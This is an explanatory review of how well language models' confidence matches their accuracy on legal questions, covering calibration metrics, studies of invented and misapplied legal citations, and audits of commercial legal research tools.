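# Calibration and expressed confidence of language models on legal questions

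## What confidence and calibration mean for a legal answer

Large language models are computer programs that generate text one token (a short word or part of one) at a time, picking each according to probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that attorneys, litigants without lawyers and even judges now draft court documents with these models. The models' legal answers are sometimes false, and a false answer can read just as well as a true one. Researchers study calibration to learn whether a number for the model's confidence can help a reader tell true answers from false ones. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Meteorologists worked out much of the arithmetic to check forecasts such as "70% chance of rain".

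Courts and agencies could use confidence scores to sort cases. Suppose an agency with a backlog of benefit appeals wants a machine to decide the routine ones and pass those it may get wrong to a human adjudicator. A low error rate is not enough for this. If the machine errs in five cases out of a hundred, the agency still has to find those five, or at least a batch of twenty that contains them. To do that, it needs a confidence score for each case that is lower where the machine is wrong.

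### Invented authorities and misdescribed ones

A legal hallucination is an answer that misstates the law or the record, whether by inventing a source or by misdescribing a real one. More broadly, "hallucination" can mean output that conflicts with the user's prompt, does not follow from the training text, or conflicts with the facts of the world. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) list all three meanings in *Large Legal Fictions* but study only the last. A lawyer may welcome a novel analogy that appears nowhere in the training text, but not a false statement of binding law.

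The best-known kind of citation error is the invented authority. Liu and colleagues collected examples of citation errors from real filings. In a 2025 federal case in Nevada, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. Anyone with access to a case database can check this by searching for it. Another of their examples is harder to catch, because a reader has to open the cited decision to find the error. A defence attorney in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a genuine decision of the state's Superior Court, for a point about proving the exact content of a defamatory statement, which the decision does not address.

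*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of commercial legal research products, counts an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cites a source that does not support it. For example, it is true that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, and an answer that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* for this is sound, but one that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, the case about police warnings, is a hallucination. Correct answers with no citation and refusals to answer are classed separately as incomplete. Magesh and colleagues consider misusing a real source potentially more dangerous than inventing one, because a working link to a real case reassures the reader.

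A source can also be real, on topic and correctly summarised, but still be the wrong one. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. The federal appellate rules contain a 30-day deadline, but they give 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An answer of "yes, 30 days" with a citation to the rule would pass checks that the rule exists and concerns appeal deadlines, but it would be wrong for this person. The paper therefore proposes checking whether the source for each important claim exists, supports the claim, applies to the facts and the jurisdiction, is current, and has the legal force that the answer gives it.

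These choices matter because we have to decide what counts as accurate before we can compare confidence with accuracy. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence. If 90 of them cite cases that exist, the model looks perfectly calibrated to a checker who only looks up names. But if only 70 cite cases that support the claim, the model is overconfident by 20 points under that stricter test. Liu and colleagues counted only missing cases and mismatched names when they compared citation errors across versions of ChatGPT, and they describe the resulting error rates as a lower bound.

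### Where the number comes from

Confidence is a number for how likely an answer is to be right, and researchers obtain it in several ways that need not agree.

Stated confidence is a number that the model writes out on request, such as "9 out of 10". It is popular because it takes only one query and works with any commercial product. But models tend to write the same few high numbers whatever the question. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics problems from three open models and found that fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. The confidence stated for wrong answers also clustered at the high end.

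Answer probability is the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer. If the question is whether an appeals court affirmed or reversed, a researcher with access to the model's probabilities can read the values for "affirmed" and "reversed" directly. Free-text answers are harder to measure because a model can phrase one holding in dozens of ways, and its probability is spread over all of them. Some providers do not release the probabilities.

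Repeat agreement needs no such access. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the generation, and calculates the share of runs that give the same answer. If seven out of ten runs answer "reversed", the agreement is 0.7. With longer answers, a person or a program first has to group the replies by meaning.

Answer probability, agreement across repeated runs and stated confidence can differ for a single answer. Suppose a model gives "affirmed" a probability of 0.6 and "reversed" 0.4. With ordinary randomness, about six runs in ten will return "affirmed", so agreement is close to the answer probability. If the operator turns the randomness off by setting the temperature to zero, every run returns the more likely word and agreement rises to 1, although the model has not changed. The same model may write 95% when asked how sure it is, because that figure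 is also generated text and need not equal 0.6. If a model reasons at length before answering, the probability of "affirmed" is close to 1 after three paragraphs in favour of affirming, but a fresh run may reason differently and reach the opposite result.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models on trivia and mathematics questions. It compared the models' stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers and with a classifier trained on the models' internal states. Stated confidence was almost unrelated to the other two measures, with a pooled rank correlation of 0.086, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. Stated confidence also shifted with the wording of the prompt. When asked for a figure from 0 to 100, the models wrote 90 or more in 13,121 of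 15,000 responses. When another prompt let them answer or pass, with one point for a right answer and two points off for a wrong one, they passed on 26.8% of those high-confidence items.

The largest of these models is small, at 7 billion parameters, and larger models seem to do better. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) scored confidence by how well it separates good answers from bad, with 0 for random ordering and 1 for perfect ordering. On factual questions with one right answer, the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.855, against 0.427 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. So we can't assume that the near-zero correlation holds for the systems that law firms buy. It does show that a result for one kind of confidence can't be applied to another.

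Agreement across repeated answers does not show that an answer is correct, and size alone does not remove this limit. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, a position paper, argues that most current methods for quantifying uncertainty measure how consistent a model is with itself, so they cannot detect a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. For example, a model that has learned an overruled precedent may repeat it every time it is asked.

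### Measuring the fit between confidence and accuracy

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into groups ("bins") with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

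The Brier score skips the grouping. It takes each answer's confidence *c*, and a result *z* that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and averages the squared differences over all *N* answers:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × sum of (*c* − *z*)²

Lower is better for both. To measure how well confidence ranks the answers, which neither does directly, researchers use the AUROC, a measure of discrimination. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes it as the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 means that the ranking is no better than chance.

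A model can be less well calibrated on the answers it gets right more often. For example, a model answers 100 legal questions, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. In the 0.9 group, 45 answers are right, so accuracy is 45/60, or 0.75, which is 0.15 below the model's confidence. In the 0.6 group, 24 answers are right, so accuracy is 24/40, or 0.6, and there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the group's share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

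If we replace the model's own figures with a confidence of 0.69 for all 100 answers, matching the overall share of right answers, there is only one group and the ECE falls to zero. Calibration is perfect by this measure, but readers can't pick out the doubtful answers because every answer has the same confidence. The last row of the table shows a better correction, which keeps the two groups separate and only lowers the inflated 0.9 to 0.75.

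| Confidence given to the 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 0.09 | 0.2220 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 for all | 0 | 0.2139 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 for 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.58 |

The useless constant also gets a better Brier score than the model's original figures. The Brier score equals a calibration penalty, minus a reward for separating answers that are more often right from those that are less often right (called resolution), plus a term that depends only on how many answers are right overall. For the original figures that is 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139. Their penalty for overconfidence is larger than their reward for resolution, so they score worse than a constant, which does not separate the answers at all.

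Real models show the same pattern. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every signal, stated confidence had a better ECE than repeat agreement (0.033 against 0.068), but repeat agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Only 28% of the answers were right, and stated confidence, once rescaled, stayed near 28% for almost every answer, which kept its ECE low but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. ECE also depends on the number of groups used to calculate it. The ECE of their internal classifier was 0.050 with 15 groups and 0.034 with 10, so small differences in ECE between studies may mean very little.

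Ranking can also mislead, although this is less of a problem for routing. In a simulation with 100,000 questions, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a score based only on the difficulty of each question. It had a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score can't show which of two answers to the same question is right, but an agency that refers whole cases could still use it to find those on which the model tends to fail.

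Each of these figures describes a model's performance on a particular set of questions. A model may be calibrated over a mixed set because its overconfidence on immigration appeals offsets its underconfidence on parking fines. An agency that handles only immigration appeals would then get overconfident answers.

### Deciding some cases and passing on the rest

Selective prediction means answering only when confidence passes a threshold and sending everything else to a person. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) applies it to judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and reports coverage and risk. Coverage is the share of cases the machine decides, and risk is the error rate among those cases. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk. In the example above, a threshold of 0.8 lets the machine decide 60 of the 100 cases and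 get 15 of them wrong, so coverage is 60% and risk is 25%. With no threshold, it would decide all 100 and get 31 wrong. If its confidence were 0.69 for every case, the agency could only let it decide all of them or none. An agency may set the threshold by weighing the harm of a wrong decision against the burden of a referral, or use conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers containing the right one at a chosen rate.

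The modest drop in the error rate from 31% to 25% comes entirely from the ranking. Rescaling 0.9 to 0.75 would still send the same 40 cases to a person. Calibration matters because it lets the agency predict the error rate before it has checked any results. An official who took the 0.9 at face value would expect six wrong decisions among the 60, but there would be fifteen. Rescaling the scores using a few hundred past cases with known answers can correct that kind of overconfidence, but it can't fix a poor ranking.

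Selective prediction also differs from abstention, in which the model itself declines to answer or chooses an option such as "not enough information". In selective prediction, an outside program applies a threshold, and it can do so for any model. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models from 2025 that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to 100 times the reward for a right one. On a benchmark of very hard questions, the models still answered nearly everything, even when their own stated confidence made abstaining the better choice. Applying an outside threshold to these confidence figures reduced losses for all ten models, which shows that the figures were of some use. GPT-5-mini's average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

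### Questions with no agreed answer

These calculations require each answer to be labeled right or wrong. Some legal questions are easy to label because court records show the answer, such as who wrote an opinion, or which court decided a case and in what year. Dahl and colleagues gave their models fourteen tasks and could check nine against existing data, including who wrote an opinion and whether the court affirmed or reversed. For the other five, such as stating a case's central holding, they had no ready reference answer. They looked instead for contradictions between two replies to the same question, since contradictory replies cannot both be true. This method catches some errors but misses any that the model repeats.

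The question of who should win a pending case may have no single correct answer. *Caveat Lector* (2024) distinguishes questions about objective legal facts from problems that require interpreting and reconciling rules, and questions whether the latter always have a single undisputed "ground truth". Magesh and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, since there may be no set of documents that definitively answers a novel or indeterminate question. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose the label "unsettled" for claims on which reasonable authorities conflict or no controlling authority exists. They add that a losing argument can still be properly supported if the answer presents it as an argument and discloses the authority against it.

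Studies of outcome prediction avoid the difficulty by treating the recorded winner as the correct answer, which lets researchers compute an ECE or an AUROC. They then measure how well a model matches one court's decision. A 5–4 judgment and a unanimous one supply the same kind of label, and a model that sides with the four dissenters is scored as wrong. If competent judges would divide 60 to 40 on a case and one of them is assigned to it at random, the calibrated confidence in the more likely result is 0.6, and more legal knowledge would not raise it.

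Low confidence can therefore have two quite different causes. The model may not know the law, or the law may be open. Statisticians call the uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge epistemic, and the uncertainty that lies in the question itself aleatoric. Better sources or more training can reduce ignorance, but they do not make judges agree. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, writes the relation as a sum for a model that predicts how a pool of experts will label an item:

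total uncertainty = expected disagreement among the experts + the model's ignorance of where the experts stand

A model might give each side a 50% chance of winning in two very different appeals. In the first, it has good grounds to expect that half of the judges would favour each party. In the second, every judge would apply the same clear statute and reach the same result, but the model has never encountered the statute and can only guess. The total uncertainty is one bit in both appeals, but it comes entirely from disagreement among judges in the first and entirely from the model's ignorance in the second. The 50% alone does not distinguish the two. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that a system that treats high uncertainty as a sign of likely error will therefore flag ambiguous questions on which the model has made no error.

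Goloburda and colleagues tested the effect by writing 539 questions in three versions each. The first had a single right answer, the second accepted any of several answers (as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third left out a fact needed to answer it. Every method was worse at separating good answers from bad when questions had several right answers instead of one. On their scale from random to perfect ordering, a measure of answer probability fell from 0.580 to 0.417, a measure of agreement between repeated runs fell from 0.511 to 0.386, and stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262, though stated confidence held up for GPT-4.1. If *N* answers are equally good, a model that has learned all of them gives each a probability of 1/*N* and varies its answer between runs, so it resembles a model that is guessing on both the probability and agreement measures.

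The version with a missing fact produced the opposite error. The models nearly always picked one reading of the question and answered it consistently, so their confidence looked high. In the appeal-deadline example, a user who forgets to mention that the opponent was a federal agency might get "30 days" in every run. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, likewise found that methods that work well on unambiguous questions perform close to randomly on ambiguous ones. These experiments used general-knowledge questions, and the analogy with contested law is imperfect because a court must choose one winner, whereas either faction is a fully correct answer to the Civil War question.

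Separating the two parts is possible in principle, but not by asking the model how sure it is. Lail had a model (OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra) predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice whose true odds the experimenter knew. The model's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die and 0.4 when a description mentioned only that the die was weighted, although its predictions were about equally far off in both conditions. A second test used 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Choosing which pairs to send to experts by estimated ignorance removed 83% more error per expert label than choosing them by total uncertainty. A much simpler rule, sending the pairs with the fewest existing labels, did about as well.

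Lail advises using experts' time where the model is ignorant, because more labels cannot remove real disagreement. That suits someone who is buying labels, but for part of its docket a court may have reason to do the reverse and use judges' time where there is real disagreement. A quick search of the statute book might fix the model's ignorance, whereas many people would want a human judge to decide a case on which competent judges would disagree, even if the model had predicted the split exactly. Finding out whether models' confidence does drop on such cases requires measuring it against the recorded disagreements of judges and lawyers.

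## Tests of recall against court records

Researchers test language models' recall by asking questions that court records can settle, such as who wrote an opinion, without giving the models a search tool or documents. A program can mark thousands of replies, and researchers can compare confidence with accuracy without first arguing about what the law is.

### Fourteen questions about federal cases

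Dahl and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. All four are long superseded, and their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The study still matters because it measured errors and confidence on the same questions, and because later researchers adapted its design for other countries.

The team drew 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts (the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts), sampling across years and regions. It sent the models more than 800,000 queries of fourteen kinds. The easiest concern facts printed at the head of a decision: whether the case exists, which court decided it, its citation and who wrote the majority opinion. The middle group requires some knowledge of the opinion or its later treatment, such as whether the court affirmed or reversed,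 a word-for-word quotation, a precedent the opinion cites, or the year the Supreme Court overruled the decision. The hardest queries ask for the facts, procedural posture, later history, core legal question or central holding of a case, or whether two decisions agree.

For nine of the fourteen tasks, a database already held the answer. The researchers checked answers about agreement between decisions, for example, against Shepard's, a commercial service that records how later cases treat earlier ones. A program compared each reply with the record, and the hallucination rate was the share of replies that did not match, with abstentions counted as non-hallucinations. This rule made a large difference to the task that asked for a quotation from an appeals court opinion. GPT-4 declined 99.9% of the time, so its hallucination rate was 0.1%. When the prompt included three worked examples, it declined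 only 36% of the time and gave a false quotation the other 64%.

For the other five tasks, GPT-4 checked pairs of replies for contradictions. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand and agreed with GPT-4 about as well as they agreed with each other. This method misses errors that appear in both replies. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the central-holding answers against Westlaw, a commercial database of cases. They deliberately favoured answers that had passed the contradiction test, which made up 115 of the 300. Only 42 of the 300 were correct, so at least 73 of the 115 consistent answers were wrong.

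### Errors by court, age and prominence

On questions with a recorded answer, hallucination rates ran from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. GPT-4 was close to guessing on some tasks. It was wrong 50% of the time about whether an appeals court had affirmed or reversed, and 45% of the time about whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed. It named the wrong author for 80% of Supreme Court opinions. On central holdings, it contradicted itself for 60% of Supreme Court cases and 83% of appeals court cases, and the true error rates must be higher because consistent answers can also be wrong.

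Errors were more common further down the court hierarchy. The models almost always named the right court for Supreme Court cases, but the question included the citation, which identifies the court because only Supreme Court decisions appear in the *U.S. Reports*. GPT-4 named the wrong court for 49% of appeals court cases, with 13 possible courts, and for 83% of district court cases, with 94. Among the appeals courts, the models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and the Second, which includes New York. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, although lawyers generally consider it the most influential appeals court.

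Among Supreme Court cases, the models made the most errors on the oldest and newest decisions and the fewest on those from the 1950s and 1960s. Dahl and colleagues also ranked these cases by prominence, using a score based on citations between decisions. For every model except Llama 2, errors fell sharply only above the 90th percentile of prominence. Wrong answers also tended to be well-known names. Llama 2, for instance, credited far too many opinions to Justice Joseph Story, who wrote the *Amistad* decision. This pattern is a problem for an agency that wants help with routine work, because a typical benefit appeal depends on regulations and lower-court decisions that few people outside the field cite.

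### Questions with a false premise

People new to an area of law often ask questions that rest on a mistake. Dahl and colleagues imitated this by asking models what a named judge had argued in dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented, and in what year the Supreme Court had overruled a decision that it had never overruled. A model passed if it did not supply the requested information.

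GPT-4 described a non-existent dissent in 69% of the Supreme Court cases and 84% of the appeals court cases, and gave a year of overruling for 53% of the cases that had never been overruled. PaLM 2 accepted nearly every false premise. Llama 2 accepted almost none, but often because it wrongly denied that the case or judge existed.

GPT-3.5 showed a similar weakness in a test that included invented case names, which make it possible to distinguish knowledge of real cases from a tendency to answer yes. The model confirmed the existence of almost every real case, but it also confirmed 66% of fake Supreme Court cases and 97% of fake district court cases. GPT-4 confirmed at most 7% of the fake cases at any court level, but it denied the existence of 17% to 24% of the real ones.

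### Confidence in the 2024 study

Three of the four models did not expose their answer probabilities, so Dahl and colleagues estimated confidence from how often a model repeated its answer. They took each model's answer with randomness turned off, drew ten more with it turned on, and recorded the share of the ten that matched the first. They then computed the expected calibration error (ECE) over ten groups of equal size.

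Over all the tasks with a recorded answer, the ECE was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. On every task, the models were more confident than their accuracy justified. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four but had a larger ECE than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, and the researchers conclude that its mistakes were more likely to mislead users than those models' mistakes. The table gives the ECE for selected tasks, using prompts with worked examples.

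| Question | Court | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Supreme Court | 0.149 | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.998 |
| Which court decided it? | Supreme Court | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| Which court decided it? | Appeals courts | 0.345 | 0.355 | 0.161 | 0.452 |
| What is its citation? | Supreme Court | 0.191 | 0.029 | 0.059 | 0.063 |
| What is its citation? | District courts | 0.099 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.051 |
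| Who wrote the opinion? | Supreme Court | 0.454 | 0.347 | 0.142 | 0.454 |
| Who wrote the opinion? | District courts | 0.320 | 0.096 | 0.045 | 0.481 |
| When did the Court overrule it? | Supreme Court | 0.377 | 0.680 | 0.154 | 0.754 |
| Do these two cases agree? | Supreme Court | 0.319 | 0.409 | 0.152 | 0.548 |

Llama 2's ECE of 0.998 in the first row is close to the maximum of 1. When given worked examples, the model answered in nearly every run that none of the real cases existed, so its confidence was close to 1 and its accuracy was 0. GPT-4's worst result was on authorship, where it was right about 20% of the time. Its ECE there was 0.454, all of it from overconfidence, which implies an average confidence of about 65%. The researchers attribute the high ECE on tasks like this one, where the possible answers form a long but limited list, to the models' tendency to answer with famous names.

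Dahl and colleagues report that calibration was worse on complex tasks and on lower courts. Their figures support the first point fairly well, though authorship, which they class as simple, was GPT-4's worst task. The second point holds for naming the court, but GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on citations and authors was lower for district courts than for the Supreme Court. This is probably because a model that is almost always wrong can still be well calibrated if its confidence is also near zero. PaLM 2 gave a wrong citation for 99.9% of district court cases but had an ECE of 0.001, because its ten further answers almost never matched its first. A user who could see that confidence score would at least know to ignore the citation, but would get no such warning about GPT-4's confident errors on authors.

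The team also rescaled the scores after the fact, which cut GPT-4's ECE from 0.190 to 0.033 and Llama 2's from 0.421 to 0.035. But rescaling left all of Llama 2's confidence scores below 0.3, so it no longer expressed high confidence in any answer. For the other three models, scores between 0.2 and 0.4 remained poorly calibrated. The study reports no AUROC, which would measure how well each model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

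### Invented citations in newer models

OpenAI's later models invent far fewer legal authorities than GPT-3.5 did, but the improvement has not been steady. Liu and colleagues collected court filings that contained false citations, reconstructed 92 prompts that could have produced them, and gave the prompts to eight successive default models of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. They checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% were false in the earlier GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% in the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024. The rate then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase too large to be plausibly due to chance.

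Newer models cite less famous cases, on which Dahl's models made most of their errors, and this may partly explain the rise, but not all of it. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmarks, and half of the cases it named had more than 500 later citations. The GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases, with a median as low as 105 later citations, yet had the lowest error rates. The newer models also put more citations in each document, which gives a reader more to check even if the error rate stays the same.

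*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) tested three models on 21 essay questions under three kinds of prompt. A law graduate checked every law and precedent mentioned in the 189 essays. With no examples or statutes in the prompt, 35% of the legal sources mentioned by OpenAI's o3 were false, compared with 12% for the older GPT-4o. Because o3 also mentioned far more sources, about 32 per essay compared with 5, its essays contained about eleven false references on average, while GPT-4o produced about one for every two essays. Adding the text of the relevant statutes to the prompt lowered the share of false sources to 23% for o3 and from 15% to 5% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

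Across all the essays, 295 of 441 mentions of precedents were false (67%), compared with 381 of 2,575 mentions of statutes (15%). This gap matters when interpreting the most recent results, which cover only statutes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models, some released as late as November 2026, on 500 questions from decided cases in Thailand. In one part of the test, the models had no search tool, and a program checked every section of law they cited against a database of Thai statutes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Its successor, Fable 5.2, invented one of 4,940, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692.

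The best models have almost stopped inventing Thai statutes, but we can't assume the same for case law. Legislatures usually number the sections of a code in sequence, so a guessed section number often exists, whereas a made-up case name and page number almost never match a real decision. Not all current models have improved this much. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, an open-weight model from Nvidia, invented 53% of the sections it cited. Extra training on legal text lowered the rate of another model, GLM 5.3 Flash, only slightly, from 14.9% to 11.1%.

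### Real laws that do not fit the question

A model may cite a section that exists but is the wrong one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also compared the models' citations with those in the court's own judgment, using an F1 score. This score combines the share of the model's citations that the court also used with the share of the court's citations that the model found. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. When answering from memory, all but one of the commercial models scored between 0.26 and 0.60, including models that invented almost no sections.

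Part of this gap is harmless. A court does not cite every provision that bears on a case, and 78% of the extra sections that models cited in the main test with a search tool came from the same statute as a section the court had used. But a Colombian benchmark that checked whether each source supported the claim often found the same kind of error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 1,042 questions to 15 models without internet access, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For 350 of the questions, a judging model classified 5,140 citations of legal provisions. It rated 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as pointing to a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% as pointing to a provision that did not exist. Human reviewers who looked up the citations in a sample of answers agreed with 91% of the judging model's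 warnings. The share of correct citations ranged from 90% for GPT-5.4 to 23% for an older Nvidia model.

A court record can be a misleading answer key if the law has changed since the decision. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 Thai decisions and found that 51% cited at least one provision that the legislature later amended or repealed. In 69 of the 74 narcotics cases in their benchmark, the court had applied law that is no longer in force. A model that answers such a question correctly under today's law can contradict the judgment. In an experiment with 13 models, replacing the old text of an amended section with the current text lowered the average score by 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Where the law no longer existed and the models had no text to read, the score fell by 0.79. They also checked 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found none that scores models on which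 version of the law they use.

### Agreement between answers

People who ask chatbots about the law mostly want to know about rent, wages or custody, and the answer depends on where they live. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) rewrote 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit to remove any sign of the country. They put each request to three models from late 2024 as if it had come from Los Angeles, London or Sydney. Using the same problem in each city let them compare legal systems whose statute books differ in size and structure. The models had to name a law and summarise it, and two lawyers checked the summaries against the text of the law.

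Small errors counted as minor hallucinations. For example, one model correctly answered that a Californian landlord has 21 days to return a deposit, but cited the subsection just before the right one. Another reply, about a defendant in Sydney who fled before trial, cited a section as allowing courts to issue arrest warrants. The section actually concerns prisoners who challenge the loss of their parole, and the lawyers marked this as a major hallucination. Error rates differed significantly between the three cities, so a rate measured in one place may not hold in another, even for the same model and problem.

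The study also supports treating low agreement between repeated replies as a warning sign. Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and graded the most frequent reply. There was a strong correlation between how often that reply recurred and how unlikely it was to contain a hallucination. The models' replies varied even though the researchers had set the temperature to zero. Only word-for-word matches counted as agreement, so some of the low scores must come from replies that made the same point in different words. This makes the strong correlation more impressive, but a user cannot work out from a correlation alone what error rate to expect at a given level of agreement.

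Agreement between different models is less reassuring. On the 305 multiple-choice questions in the Colombian benchmark, the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, and if their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right on about 98% of questions. Manrique and colleagues found that the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one option was attractive but false. An agency that used several models as a panel and referred only the cases on which they disagreed would miss these shared errors.

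Readers can't rely on how directly an answer addresses the question either. Across 11,055 free-text answers, Manrique and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between scores for directness and scores for how well the answer matched an expert's reference answer.

### Facts about law and legal judgment

Tests against court records are a good place to begin studying confidence because they clearly identify errors of fact about the law. When the models in Dahl's study named the wrong author of an opinion with high confidence, they were overconfident, and no lawyer could defend the answer as a reasonable view. These errors are also the easiest to fix by other means, since a clerk or a search program can find an opinion's author in seconds. However, later audits show that commercial research products that search before answering still misstate the law.

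Models often do badly in these tests on questions that are easy for people. In the Colombian benchmark, their lowest average scores on short written answers were 0.24 out of 1 for naming the judge who decided a case and 0.28 for saying whether a given provision exists. They scored 0.43 on balancing competing principles and 0.51 on explaining the difference between two legal concepts. Two factors may partly explain the gap: some of the questions about judges concerned rulings too recent for the models to know, and open questions offer more ways to earn partial credit. Still, a model whose confidence perfectly matched its accuracy on this material would send the referral queue many questions that a database could answer, and would itself answer some that call for judgment.

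Deciding a case also takes more than knowing the sources. Akarajaradwong and colleagues removed the need for recall in one version of their test by including in the prompt the sections that the court had applied. The commercial models then reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers. The other answers may include both plain mistakes and positions that another judge could have taken. The Japanese essays show a similar gap between citing law and applying it. o3 made false references about three times as often as GPT-4o, but the law professors who marked the essays gave it 29.8 points out of 100 and GPT-4o 16.2. They often criticised weak application of the law to the facts, and supplying the statutes did little to change that.

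Human markers can also disagree with an automatic judge about which answers are useful. In the Colombian study, the judging model marked 8.8% of a sample of answers as useful to a practising lawyer, while the human reviewers marked 41.8% as useful. The two ranked the models in nearly the same order, so such a judge can help a buyer choose between products. But a calibration curve depends on the actual share of right answers, so it would look very different with each set of marks.

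Sometimes the recorded answer is open to dispute. One of the five multiple-choice questions that all 15 models missed in Colombia asks when life becomes an interest that the criminal law protects. Manrique and colleagues list contested doctrine as the likely cause. The answer key still has a single correct option, so a model gets no credit for recognising the dispute.

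## Audits of legal research products and records of false citations in court

The models in the recall tests had to answer from memory. Companies that sell legal research to lawyers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection and then writes its answer from what it found. Vendors have advertised this design as a cure for hallucination. Researchers audit these products from outside by submitting questions and grading the replies. Court records show which false citations reached a judge and got noticed.

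### How a legal research product answers

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system converts a user's question into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar content have similar embeddings, so the system searches for cases, statutes or articles whose embeddings are close to the question's. It may then filter the results and extract passages. A language model receives the passages with the question and writes an answer that links to the sources. If a user asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the system can look up the case and copy the date, rather than relying on the model to generate the year from what it learned in training.

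The search may return the wrong document. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials. The product relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a similar phrase with an unrelated meaning. When they asked whether a court should dismiss a wrongful death suit after a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI, from Thomson Reuters, retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on negligence law. A lawyer would identify the legal issue before searching, but a program that matches text may skip that step.

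The model may misread a document even when it has the right one. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also owned by Thomson Reuters, cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money, but the Supreme Court held the opposite. In another answer, the product presented a statement by the defendant, the company behind the game Second Life, as a ruling by the court.

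A document can also be relevant and correctly summarised but no longer good law. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars as valid and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it. Westlaw's product sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product adds citations after writing the text and leaves out cases that carry a warning flag, which would leave readers without links for the claims that most need checking.

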